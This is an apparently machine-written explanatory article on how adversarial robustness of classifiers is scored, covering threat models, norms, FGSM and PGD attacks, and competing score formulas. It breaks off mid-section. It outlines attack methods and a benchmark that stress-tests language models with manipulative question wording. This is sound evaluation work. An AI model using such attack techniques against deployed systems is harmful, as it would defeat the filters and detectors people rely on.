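# Scoring a classifier's adversarial robustness by its drop in performance: what the scores measure and where they mislead

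## Adversarial inputs and the quantity a score tries to estimate

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of held-back test inputs that it labels correctly. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how a classifier handles inputs that somebody has altered to cause a mistake, and for many classifiers a very small alteration is enough. An input altered in this way, within stated limits, is an adversarial input (most of the literature says "adversarial example"). An adversarial robustness score is meant to measure how well a classifier withstands such inputs, usually by its accuracy under attack or the drop from its ordinary accuracy.

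In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 0.007 on the scale used by the image classifier GoogLeNet, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture.

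Spammers have a clear motive to fool a classifier. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017; first published in a journal in 2014) trained several simple spam filters on 10,000 emails. Each filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and flags the message if the total is high enough. The simulated spammer knows the weights and may insert innocent words or disguise suspicious ones, up to a fixed number per message. When that limit reached somewhere between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter, every spam message in the test set passed as legitimate. A reader would notice that many changes, but the spammer doesn't need to hide them as long as the message can still sell something.

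### The threat model, the budget and the norms

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda photograph for one of a gibbon, and then "gibbon" would be the right answer. So a claim about robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. They also point out that the attacker's goal varies widely. For some purposes, any error counts as a success for the attacker. In malware detection, the defender may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but hardly at all about the reverse.

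For images, the usual limit on what the attacker may change is a budget, written ε: the altered input must lie within distance ε of the original. Researchers choose ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same for every input within reach. "Distance" needs a rule, and the rule is the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a change v with entries v₁ to vₙ:

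‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Four norms are in common use. Two come from setting p to 1 or 2, and the other two are defined separately. In a toy image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, an attacker might brighten the first pixel by 0.3 and the second by 0.4 and leave the other two unchanged.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of the toy change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |
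| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 |

The same alteration has a different size under each of the four norms, so a budget is meaningful only if its norm is stated. The norms also permit quite different attacks. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, as in the panda picture, while an ℓ0 budget lets the attacker change a few entries completely, as in the spammer's case. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, sets the budget at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger pictures of ImageNet.

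Norm-bounded changes do not resemble a real attacker's very closely, and the people who use these norms mostly admit it. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although passing the test guarantees nothing outside it. For malware, even the idea of a small distance may be irrelevant, since the attacker only has to keep the program's harmful behaviour intact.

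### Two accuracies

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to input x, and y for the correct label. The test set has n such pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy is then the plain average:

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

True robust accuracy puts a minimum inside the sum:

true robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

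The minimum runs over every change δ that the budget allows. An input scores 1 only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of these changes, of which there are an astronomical number. Because δ = 0 is always allowed, true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the two are equal when the budget is zero.

A robustness score is meant to estimate this second quantity, which in general nobody can compute. Croce and colleagues note that for the common norms the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method handles every case in reasonable time), even for networks with a single layer. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because a few thousand draws give a good estimate of an average, but the minimum depends on the rarest cases. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance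 of catching even one failure.

### What an attack can establish, and what a proof can

In practice, researchers run an attack, a procedure that searches the allowed changes to an input for one that causes an error. If the attack finds one, the classifier is not robust on that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered input. If the attack fails, the classifier may still not be robust, because the attack tries only some of the allowed changes and an untried one may still cause an error. Measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy for the same inputs.

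An upper bound can be very loose. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% under a quick attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. The classifier has to give that square some label, which is wrong for pictures of every other class, so the 70% reflected the weakness of the attack.

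Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the classifier's correct answer. Every certified input counts toward true robust accuracy, but an input without a proof may also be robust, because the proof method may have been too crude to show it.

Suppose a test set has 100 inputs, and a proof shows that the classifier will label 40 of them correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack leaves 55 still correct, which must include those 40 if the proof and the attack are both valid. The other 45 are definite failures, counting any that the classifier got wrong before the attack. That leaves 15 inputs with neither a proof nor a successful attack, so true robust accuracy is somewhere between 40% and 55%. This range can only narrow, as better attacks lower the upper bound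 or better proofs raise the lower one. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of their ranking because certification often underestimates robustness badly, especially for models whose training did not include it, and they expect the upper bounds to be much closer to the truth. That expectation is reasonable when the attacks are strong, but it could still be wrong.

### How the basic attacks search

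Most attacks on neural networks reuse the machinery of training. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the input lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

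The attack moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down, whichever direction raises the loss. One explanation for why such a small change does so much damage uses a model that adds up weighted inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the shift is 10.5, although no single input has visibly moved. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so it does much less harm.

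For a model that is a weighted sum, the single step finds the worst change the budget allows. The spammer can find it too, by working through the words in order of weight. Measured robust accuracy therefore equals true robust accuracy for such models. For neural networks, it may be only an upper bound, because the direction that raises the loss changes as the input changes.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, moves a short distance α in the direction of the gradient's sign, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

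xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

Here Π denotes the pulling-back step. Since the outcome may depend on the starting point, careful testers repeat the procedure from several starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of test images and found the final losses tightly bunched, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but acknowledged that the search could have missed rare, isolated changes with a far higher loss.

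"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also reports results for one CIFAR-10 network, trained on attacked images to make it more robust, under several attacks, all at a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Since the network's accuracy under the worst attack within that budget can be no higher than 45.8%, the one-step result overstates its robustness by at least 10 percentage points.

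Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner describe an early version that minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original and the loss computed for a chosen wrong label. It repeats this with different weights and keeps the closest adversarial input it finds. This gives a distance for each test input, which is zero if the classifier already gets that input wrong. For any budget ε, the measured robust accuracy is the fraction of distances greater than ε. The search may miss a closer adversarial input, so the distance it reports may be too large but never too small.

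### What the attacker knows

All of these attacks need the gradient, so they assume white-box access, which means complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. An attacker with black-box access lacks that knowledge. Depending on the setting, she may be able to submit a limited number of queries, see the predicted probabilities, or see only the final label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists the two kinds of access separately in its taxonomy of attacks. A common black-box method is to build adversarial inputs against a substitute model and hope they also fool the real target.

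Accuracy under attack can vary widely with the attacker's access to the network. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against 7-step PGD, and with full access the attack left 50.0% of the images correctly classified. When they computed the changes on a separately trained copy instead, 64.2% stayed correct. With a copy trained only on ordinary images, the figure was 86.0%, barely below the network's accuracy on clean images.

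Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing on a principle borrowed from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that is robust to an attacker who knows everything about it is also robust to one who knows less, but the reverse is not true. However, a model that resists a particular white-box attack program may still be vulnerable to a program that uses less information. Some models have gradients that fail to guide a white-box attack to the adversarial inputs that exist (gradient masking), and an attack that only submits queries may succeed against them. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, includes one that only submits queries.

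### From spam filters to curves

Researchers were scoring classifiers under attack before the well-known adversarial image of a panda appeared. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could be used to find words to add to a spam message to get it past another. Work on spam, malware and network intrusion continued through the following decade, mostly with a separate test procedure for each application.

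Biggio and colleagues wanted a general way to test classifiers under attack. They objected that ordinary testing assumes future inputs will resemble the ones already collected, an assumption that an adaptive adversary breaks. They proposed that designers simulate the attack before deployment, repeat it at increasing strength, and plot performance against strength. In the spam study, strength was the number of words the attacker could change. They measured performance by how much spam the filter caught while its false alarms stayed at or below 10%, because losing a real email is worse than letting some spam through.

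The comparison covered eight filters, built from two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes each. Without an attack they performed almost identically, so a designer could have picked any of them. As the attack grew stronger, their performance fell at very different rates, and one filter, logistic regression with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, stayed clearly ahead of the rest at every attack strength. In a second study, on intrusion detection, the attacker added malicious samples to the training data. The setting that performed slightly better without an attack became the worse one once those samples made up about 1% of the data.

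Some attacks have no obvious measure of strength to vary. For a system that checks both face and fingerprint, the same study assumed a perfect fake of one trait at a time. The rate of wrongly accepted impostors rose from 0.1% to 10% with the fake face and to about 70% with the fake fingerprint. According to the paper, perfect fakes may be too pessimistic an assumption, so these numbers describe a worst case.

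Neural network researchers adopted the plot with ε on the horizontal axis. Mądry and colleagues drew these robustness curves for their own models. On handwritten digits, accuracy stays high up to ε = 0.3, the budget used in training, and drops sharply soon after, so a score taken only at 0.3 would miss the drop.

### Four choices behind every score

The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) defines robustness as a function of the algorithm, the data and the manipulation, and measures it relative to performance without manipulation. This definition seems right, and it implies that a classifier's robustness can't be defined apart from the data and the manipulation. Every reported score therefore depends on four choices, even if the report doesn't mention them.

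The score depends on the baseline performance, the attack, the budget and the test inputs. The attack is defined by its number of steps and restarts and the information about the model it can use. The budget and its norm determine which changes to an input count. Papers also differ in which test inputs they include. Some count an adversarial input only if the classifier labelled the original correctly, while others count any change of label, even if the original label was wrong.

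## The scores in use and their formulas

The name "Adversarial Robustness Score" has no standard definition. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (Hartl, Bachl and colleagues, 2019) uses it for how far an attacker has to alter malicious network traffic before a detector lets it through. That score has no upper limit. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) uses the same name for a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a language model's confidence changes when someone words a question manipulatively. It does not take accuracy into account. Most other papers report accuracy under attack or a drop in accuracy, but they differ in which inputs they count and what they divide by.

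### A distance, for intrusion detectors

Hartl and colleagues built a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of earlier elements. It reads network packets and labels each flow (roughly, all the packets of one connection) as an attack or as harmless. They trained and tested it on two public datasets, each with more than 2 million flows. On one of them, CIC-IDS-2017, the network labelled 99.7% of flows correctly and detected 99.1% of the attacks.

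The simulated attacker may change only two features, the length of a packet and the time since the previous packet. She may only increase them, because a shorter packet would carry less information and a shorter gap might require data to travel faster than it physically can. She may alter only the packets she sends, except in botnet and backdoor traffic, where she controls both ends. A version of Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change, measured as the sum of the changes (ℓ1), that makes the detector label the flow harmless. The target is 55% confidence in that label, to leave a margin for random network delays that will disturb the timing before the packets arrive.

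Each attack flow s now has a distance dₛ, which is infinite if the search failed. The score is the average of the smaller half of these distances:

ARS = (1/⌈N/2⌉) · Σ dₛ, over the ⌈N/2⌉ flows with the smallest distances

Here N is the number of flows, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of that, rounded up. For six flows with distances 1, 2, 3, 8, 20 and ∞, the score is the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. It would still be 2 if the search had failed on the last three flows, but it would be infinite if the search had failed on four. A higher score is better, but a score of 1 has no special meaning. Scores aren't comparable between systems that use different features or scale them differently.

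Other researchers often report the average or the median of the minimum distances. The median ignores failed searches and extreme values, but it can be misleading when the distances are very uneven. Averaging only the distances below the median is a compromise. The paper admits that the 50% threshold is arbitrary, but defends it on the grounds that an attacker who can disguise most of her traffic has succeeded.

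The paper breaks down the CIC-IDS-2017 results by type of attack. For port scans through a firewall, the share of flows that the detector caught never fell below 66%, so it never reached the threshold and the score is infinite. The detector could still miss up to a third of those scans, although an infinite score suggests that it is invulnerable. For such cases, the paper suggests reporting the share of flows that the attacker could disguise. By contrast, the detector easily caught slow-request denial-of-service attacks (labeled "DoS SlowHTTPTest" in the collection) in their original form, but small changes were enough to hide them.

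An infinite score also depends heavily on the threat model. When the researchers removed packet length and timing from the detector's inputs, it resisted the attack completely, because the attacker had nothing left to change. The detector still classified 99.3% of flows correctly on CIC-IDS-2017, down from 99.7%. But nobody had tested it against an attacker who could alter other features.

The team also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked flows to the training data. The score then rose steadily for several attack types in the second collection, UNSW-NB15. On both collections, the search soon stopped finding disguises for a significant number of flows in most categories. From that point, the score is infinite and can't reflect further improvement. Finite scores are upper bounds, as are all distances found by a search.

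### A shift in confidence, for language models

*MIRROR* is a benchmark that tests whether language models can judge their own abilities. In its adversarial experiment, Wang gave each model 320 questions in a manipulative wording and 320 matched questions in a plain one. The manipulation might be a claim that leading experts agree on something, a claim that most people give a certain answer, or a remark that the question is trivially easy or extremely hard. The benchmark then records several signals of confidence, which it calls channels. They include how many points the model bets on its answer, whether it declines to answer, whether it asks for a tool, and how much it hedges. With each signal scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

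ARS = average, over all attack types and channels, of 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mean signal on the plain questions and s′ the mean signal on the manipulated ones. If the average bet falls from 0.8 to 0.6, that combination contributes 0.8 to the average. It also contributes 0.8 if the bet rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so an overconfident model that becomes suitably cautious loses as much as a cautious one that becomes reckless.

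A score of 1 means that none of the mean signals changed between the two conditions, but the model may still behave badly. The formula doesn't include whether the answers were right, so a model that bets heavily on wrong answers in both conditions can score 1. The formula also compares only means, so a model whose bets rise by 0.3 on half the questions and fall by 0.3 on the other half can score 1 because the two shifts cancel.

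The 14 models in the experiment scored between 0.937 and 0.991, and Wang concludes that their calibration (the match between confidence and correctness) is robust to these framings. But the formula can show only that average confidence stayed roughly the same, not that it matched correctness. gpt-oss-120b had the top score, 0.991, but answered only 28% of the questions correctly in the benchmark's basic test. Averaging over channels also hides weak spots. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.937 overall, but only 0.59 for its bets when the question appealed to authority.

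### Drops, ratios and survival rates

The remaining scores compare performance before and after an attack. Write A for clean accuracy and A′ for measured robust accuracy. The two simplest measures of the loss are:

absolute drop = A − A′

relative drop = (A − A′) / A

The relative drop is also called the performance drop rate. A value of 0.5 means that the attack removed half of the classifier's original accuracy, and a value of 1 means that it removed all of it. Lower is better for both measures.

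Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, report the complement. They compared seven kinds of binarized network, which restrict their internal numbers to +1 and −1 so that they can run on small devices. These networks differ in clean accuracy, so the researchers divided it out:

accuracy ratio = A′ / A = 1 − relative drop

Whether this division makes the comparison fairer is a separate question, since it also rewards a network for being poor to begin with.

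Zhao and colleagues combine the results of several attacks into a Robustness Score. The printed formula adds up the ratios, but the published scores are averages. For an ordinary, uncompressed network on CIFAR-10, the ratios under five white-box attacks were 56.68%, 7.87%, 36.97%, 25.17% and 34.11%. They add up to 160.8%, but the published score is 32.16%, a fifth of that.

The average can also mislead because it depends on which attacks are included. The 56.68% comes from the single-step fast gradient sign method and the 7.87% from PGD, and a real attacker with full access would use PGD. Adding another weak attack would raise the score without any change to the network.

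Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, a benchmark of 49 standard image classifiers and over a thousand machine-designed ones, count inputs differently. Their Adversarial Robustness (AR) is:

AR = (inputs correct both before and after the attack) / (inputs correct before the attack)

This is a survival rate, and a value of 1 means the attack turned no correct answer into a wrong one. It equals one minus the attack success rate, provided the success rate also excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Tang and colleagues also use a stricter version in which an input must survive every attack in a set.

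The survival rate and the accuracy ratio have the same denominator but different numerators. The survival rate counts only inputs that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack, so it never exceeds 1. The accuracy ratio counts every input that the classifier gets right after the attack, including any it got wrong at first. It can therefore exceed 1 if the attack corrects more answers than it breaks, which a strong attack is unlikely to do but random noise sometimes might.

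Another way to combine the two accuracies is their harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2 · A · A′ / (A + A′)

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy C and accuracy under attack A, 2CA/(C + A), penalises imbalance between the two. A classifier with perfect clean accuracy and no accuracy under attack has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0. A harmonic mean of 1 requires perfect accuracy in both conditions. The score doesn't measure the drop in accuracy, so a classifier that falls from 0.90 to 0.45 scores 0.60, as does one that stays at 0.60 under attack.

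### Exponential scores

Some models predict a quantity instead of a category, so they have an error but no accuracy. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, designed three scores for this case. They measure error as the root mean square error: square the gap between forecast and truth at each time step, average the squares, and take the root. If E is the error before the attack and E′ the error after it, the Performance Robustness Score is:

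PRS = min( exp(1 − E′/E), 1 )

The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means the attack left the error unchanged or reduced it. A 10% rise in error gives 0.90, a doubling gives 0.37, and a tripling gives 0.14.

The researchers attacked two kinds of forecasting model, changing the predicted wind speeds by at most about half a metre per second. PGD raised the average error of the models that forecast single wind farms from 12.90% of installed capacity to 15.30%, and their PRS was 0.79. It raised the error of the models that forecast the whole of Germany from 5.24% to 46.18%, and their PRS was 0.05.

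Putting these average errors into the formula gives 0.83 for the wind farms and 0.0004 for Germany. These differ from the published scores, which are averages of a PRS computed separately for each forecast. For Germany, a minority of forecasts that the attack barely affected could raise the average from practically zero to 0.05.

Because PRS is capped at 1, a forecast that improves can't offset one that gets worse, and the average score can fall below 1 even when the average error doesn't rise. If one forecast's error doubles from 4 to 8 and another's halves from 8 to 4, the average error stays the same, but the scores are 0.37 and 1, which average 0.68. Random noise slightly reduced the German models' average error, from 5.24% to 5.22%, yet their PRS under noise was 0.93.

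An attacker may also want a particular false forecast, such as steadily rising output. The Deformation Robustness Score covers this. Let D be the distance from the original forecast to the attacker's target, and D′ the distance from the attacked forecast to the same target:

DRS = min( exp(1 − D/D′), 1 )

A value of 1 means the attack brought the forecast no closer to the target, and halving the distance gives 0.37. If the attacker only wants the forecast to fall within a range, D and D′ measure the distance to that range.

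From the victim's side, both kinds of damage matter. An attack may miss its target and still ruin the forecast. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score therefore combines the two:

TARS = (1 + β²) · PRS · DRS / (β² · PRS + DRS)

With β = 1, the TARS is the harmonic mean of the PRS and the DRS, and a larger β gives more weight to the DRS. A TARS of 1 requires both to be 1. When the attacker tried to push the German forecasts into a low range, the ordinary models had a PRS of 0.12, a DRS of 0.59 and a TARS of 0.10. The harmonic mean of 0.12 and 0.59 is 0.20, so here too the published TARS depends on averaging the scores of individual forecasts. Adversarial training raised the TARS for this attack to 0.67.

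Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, adapted the PRS to classifiers. They measure performance by mean average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the recordings that contain a species above those that don't. Since higher is better for precision and worse for error, they turned the fraction over. With P for precision before the attack and P′ for precision after it:

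PRS = min( exp(1 − P/P′), 1 )

Under one type of attack, adversarial training raised the PRS of a bird-sound classifier from 0.74 to 0.89. If each score came from one clean precision and one precision under attack, the classifier would have kept about 77% of its clean precision with ordinary training and about 90% with adversarial training. Low scores are easier to misread, because a classifier that keeps about 18% of its clean precision gets a PRS of 0.01, which looks like total failure.

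| Score | Range | Better | What a value of 1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS for intrusion detectors | 0 to ∞ | higher | an average distance of 1 over the easiest half |
| ARS for language models | 0 to 1 | higher | no mean signal of confidence moved |
| Measured robust accuracy | 0 to 1 | higher | every input correct after this attack |
| Absolute drop | at most 1; can be negative | lower | all correct before the attack, none after |
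| Relative drop | at most 1; can be negative | lower | no accuracy left |
| Accuracy ratio | 0 upward; rarely above 1 | higher | no net loss of accuracy |
| Survival rate | 0 to 1 | higher | no correct answer broken |
| Attack success rate | 0 to 1 | lower | an error on every input counted |
| Harmonic mean | 0 to 1 | higher | perfect accuracy before and after |
| PRS | 0 to 1 | higher | performance no worse than before |
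| DRS | 0 to 1 | higher | output no closer to the attacker's target |
| TARS | 0 to 1 | higher | PRS and DRS both 1 |

### One test, many scores

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right before an attack. After the attack, it gets 450 of those 900 wrong, but it gets 20 of the 100 initial errors right. An attack can correct errors like this if it only tries to change the classifier's label, without regard to what the right label is.

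Clean accuracy is 0.90. Measured robust accuracy is 0.47 if the tester counts all correct answers after the attack (450 + 20), or 0.45 if she counts every initial error as a failure. The second method agrees better with the definition of true robust accuracy, because the budget always allows a change of zero, and the classifier gets all 100 of the initial errors wrong without any change. The figure of 0.47 is still a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it is looser than necessary.

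This choice carries through to every score that uses A′:

| Score | Initial errors count as failures | Corrected errors count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Measured robust accuracy | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Absolute drop | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Relative drop | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| PRS from accuracies | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The survival rate is 450/900, or 0.50, under either convention because it excludes the initial errors. It equals the accuracy ratio in the left-hand column but not in the right-hand column, where the accuracy ratio also counts the 20 corrected inputs.

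The attack success rate has more variants. The attack caused errors on 450 of the 900 inputs that were correct at first, which gives 0.50. Some testers divide by all 1,000 inputs and count every initial error as a success, which gives 550/1,000, or 0.55. If they count only the inputs that are wrong after the attack, the result is 530/1,000, or 0.53. If any change of label counts as a success, the 20 corrected inputs are successes, while the other 80 initial errors count only if they moved from one wrong label to another. The rate is then between 0.47 and 0.55, and the four counts given above aren't enough to determine it.

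The PRS varies the most. The bird-sound version, applied to accuracies, gives exp(1 − 0.90/0.45), or 0.37. The wind-power version uses a ratio of errors, and Heinrich and colleagues allow any non-negative measure of error in place of the root mean square. With error rates, it gives exp(1 − 0.55/0.10), or 0.01. The results differ because accuracy halved while the error rate rose more than fivefold, and the exponential widens the gap.

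Following the wind-power procedure exactly gives a third result. It scores each input separately, with an error of 0 or 1. The 450 answers that the attack made wrong score 0, and the 450 that stayed correct score 1. The 100 initial errors also score 1, because the attack didn't make them worse. The average is 0.55. By coincidence, this equals one of the attack success rates above, for which a high value is bad.

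The example doesn't give enough information to compute either Adversarial Robustness Score. The distance score requires the distance each input had to move. It would be finite, because more than half of the inputs are wrong after the attack. The language-model score requires confidence signals. With accuracy as the only signal, its formula would give one minus the absolute drop, which is 0.57 when corrected errors count as correct.

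### What a report has to state

Unless a paper defines its score, a result of 0.50 from this test could be either the share of accuracy the classifier kept or the share it lost. This ambiguity is the easiest to clear up. Others require details that results tables often omit, such as the number of test images. Zhao and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 test set for white-box attacks but only 500 random images for black-box ones. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

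| What to state | Why the number is unclear without it |
|---|---|
| Formula and direction | 0.50 may be accuracy kept or accuracy lost |
| Clean accuracy | a ratio of 0.50 fits a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.60 to 0.30 |
| Which inputs count, and how initial errors count | the attack success rate in the example ranges from 0.47 to 0.55 |
| Measure of performance | the PRS in the example is 0.37 from accuracies and 0.01 from error rates |
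| Order of averaging | the German wind forecasts score 0.05 forecast by forecast and 0.0004 from average errors |
| How several attacks or signals are combined | an average of 0.937 can contain a 0.59 |
| Attack, with its steps, restarts and access to the model | one network's accuracy ratio was 56.68% under a single-step attack and 7.87% under PGD |
| Budget and norm, or the permitted changes | a detector that ignores the only two features an attacker may alter scores infinity |
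| Treatment of failed attacks | an infinite distance can hide the fact that a third of the attacks succeed |
| Test inputs and their number | small samples leave a margin of several percentage points |

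## What the arithmetic shows about the baseline

Clean accuracy, measured robust accuracy and the survival rate aren't three independent facts about a classifier, because any two of them determine the third. Suppose a test set has n inputs, the classifier gets c of them right before the attack, and s of those c are still right afterwards. If every initial error also counts as an error under attack, then:

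measured robust accuracy = s/n = (c/n) · (s/c) = clean accuracy · survival rate

With A and A′ for the two accuracies, as before, and S for the survival rate, this is A′ = A · S. Both drops follow:

absolute drop = A − A′ = A · (1 − S)

relative drop = (A − A′) / A = 1 − S

So the relative drop is the attack success rate among the inputs that the classifier got right at first. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, calculate their attack success rates from the two accuracies in exactly this way. If testers count corrected errors as correct, the identity needs one more term:

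A′ = A · S + (1 − A) · R

Here R is the share of initial errors that the attack accidentally corrects. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, this gives 0.90 · 0.50 + 0.10 · 0.20 = 0.47.

The choice of baseline determines how the score depends on A. Robust accuracy keeps A as a factor, and the relative drop cancels it. The absolute drop also keeps A, but a higher A makes that score worse when the same fraction of correct answers survives. If half survive, a classifier that starts at 90% loses 45 points and one that starts at 60% loses 30.

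### Two models that change places

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Measured robust accuracy | 57% | 49% |
| Absolute drop | 38 points | 21 points |
| Relative drop | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Survival rate | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Model A is right more often under attack, but model B has the smaller drop by either measure. This reversal happens whenever one model's lead in clean accuracy is proportionally larger than the other's lead in survival rate. Here A's clean accuracy is 1.36 times B's, while B's survival rate is only 1.17 times A's.

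Real results contain the same pattern. Wei and colleagues trained copies of one network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with different methods of adversarial training, most of them named after the attack that supplies the training images. They then ran AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Five of the results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Attack success rate (initially correct inputs) |
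|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.38% | 62.49% | 17.10% |
| TRADES | 80.20% | 64.69% | 19.34% |
| DI-FGSM | 79.61% | 66.00% | 17.10% |
| MI-FGSM | 78.86% | 61.78% | 21.66% |
| VNI-FGSM | 62.17% | 49.17% | 20.91% |

TRADES has higher accuracy under attack than PGD training but a worse attack success rate. PGD and DI-FGSM training tie on attack success rate, although the DI-FGSM network is 3.5 points more accurate under attack. Ranking by the relative drop is hardest to justify in the bottom two rows, where it puts VNI-FGSM training slightly ahead of MI-FGSM training, although the VNI-FGSM network is 12.6 points less accurate under attack and nearly 17 points less accurate without an attack.

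### A classifier that always gives the same answer

No attack can change the output of a program that ignores its input and always answers "cat", so both of its drops are 0 and its survival rate is 1, the best possible values. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are cats, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%, which shows that it is a poor classifier. On unbalanced data, though, robust accuracy may be high even for a useless classifier. If 90% of incoming mail is spam, a filter that always answers "spam" is 90% accurate with or without an attack, even though it discards every real message.

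*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) gives a toy problem in which a constant classifier has the best robust accuracy that any classifier can reach. The inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. One classifier labels every point correctly. An attacker with a budget of ε can push any point into a neighbouring strip, where this classifier gives the opposite label, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The constant classifier that always answers "positive" is right half of the time, before and after the attack.

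There is a catch, though. Once the attacker has moved a point into the next strip, the opposite label is the correct one there. The usual assumption that the budget is too small to change the right answer fails in this example, and the verdict on the two classifiers depends on what counts as an adversarial input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, set out three definitions from earlier theoretical work. An altered input may count because the classifier's label changed, because the label is wrong for the original input, or because it is wrong for the altered input. Applied to the strips, they give these failure rates:

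| What counts as a failure | Perfect classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The label changed | 100% | 0% |
| The label is wrong for the original input | 100% | 50% |
| The label is wrong for the altered input | 0% | 100% |

Robust accuracy uses the definition in the middle row. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, the three definitions are nearly the same when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. They differ more when clean accuracy is low, which is when the choice of baseline matters most. For model B, 30% of the inputs are already failures before the attack if predictions are compared with the original label, but under the top row's definition they count as failures only if the attack changes the predicted label.

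### The argument over dividing by clean accuracy

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests black-box attacks on defended ImageNet classifiers. It reports attack success rates because the classifiers differ in clean accuracy, so robust accuracy would reflect the starting level as much as the resistance to attack. Dividing by clean accuracy separates these two effects.

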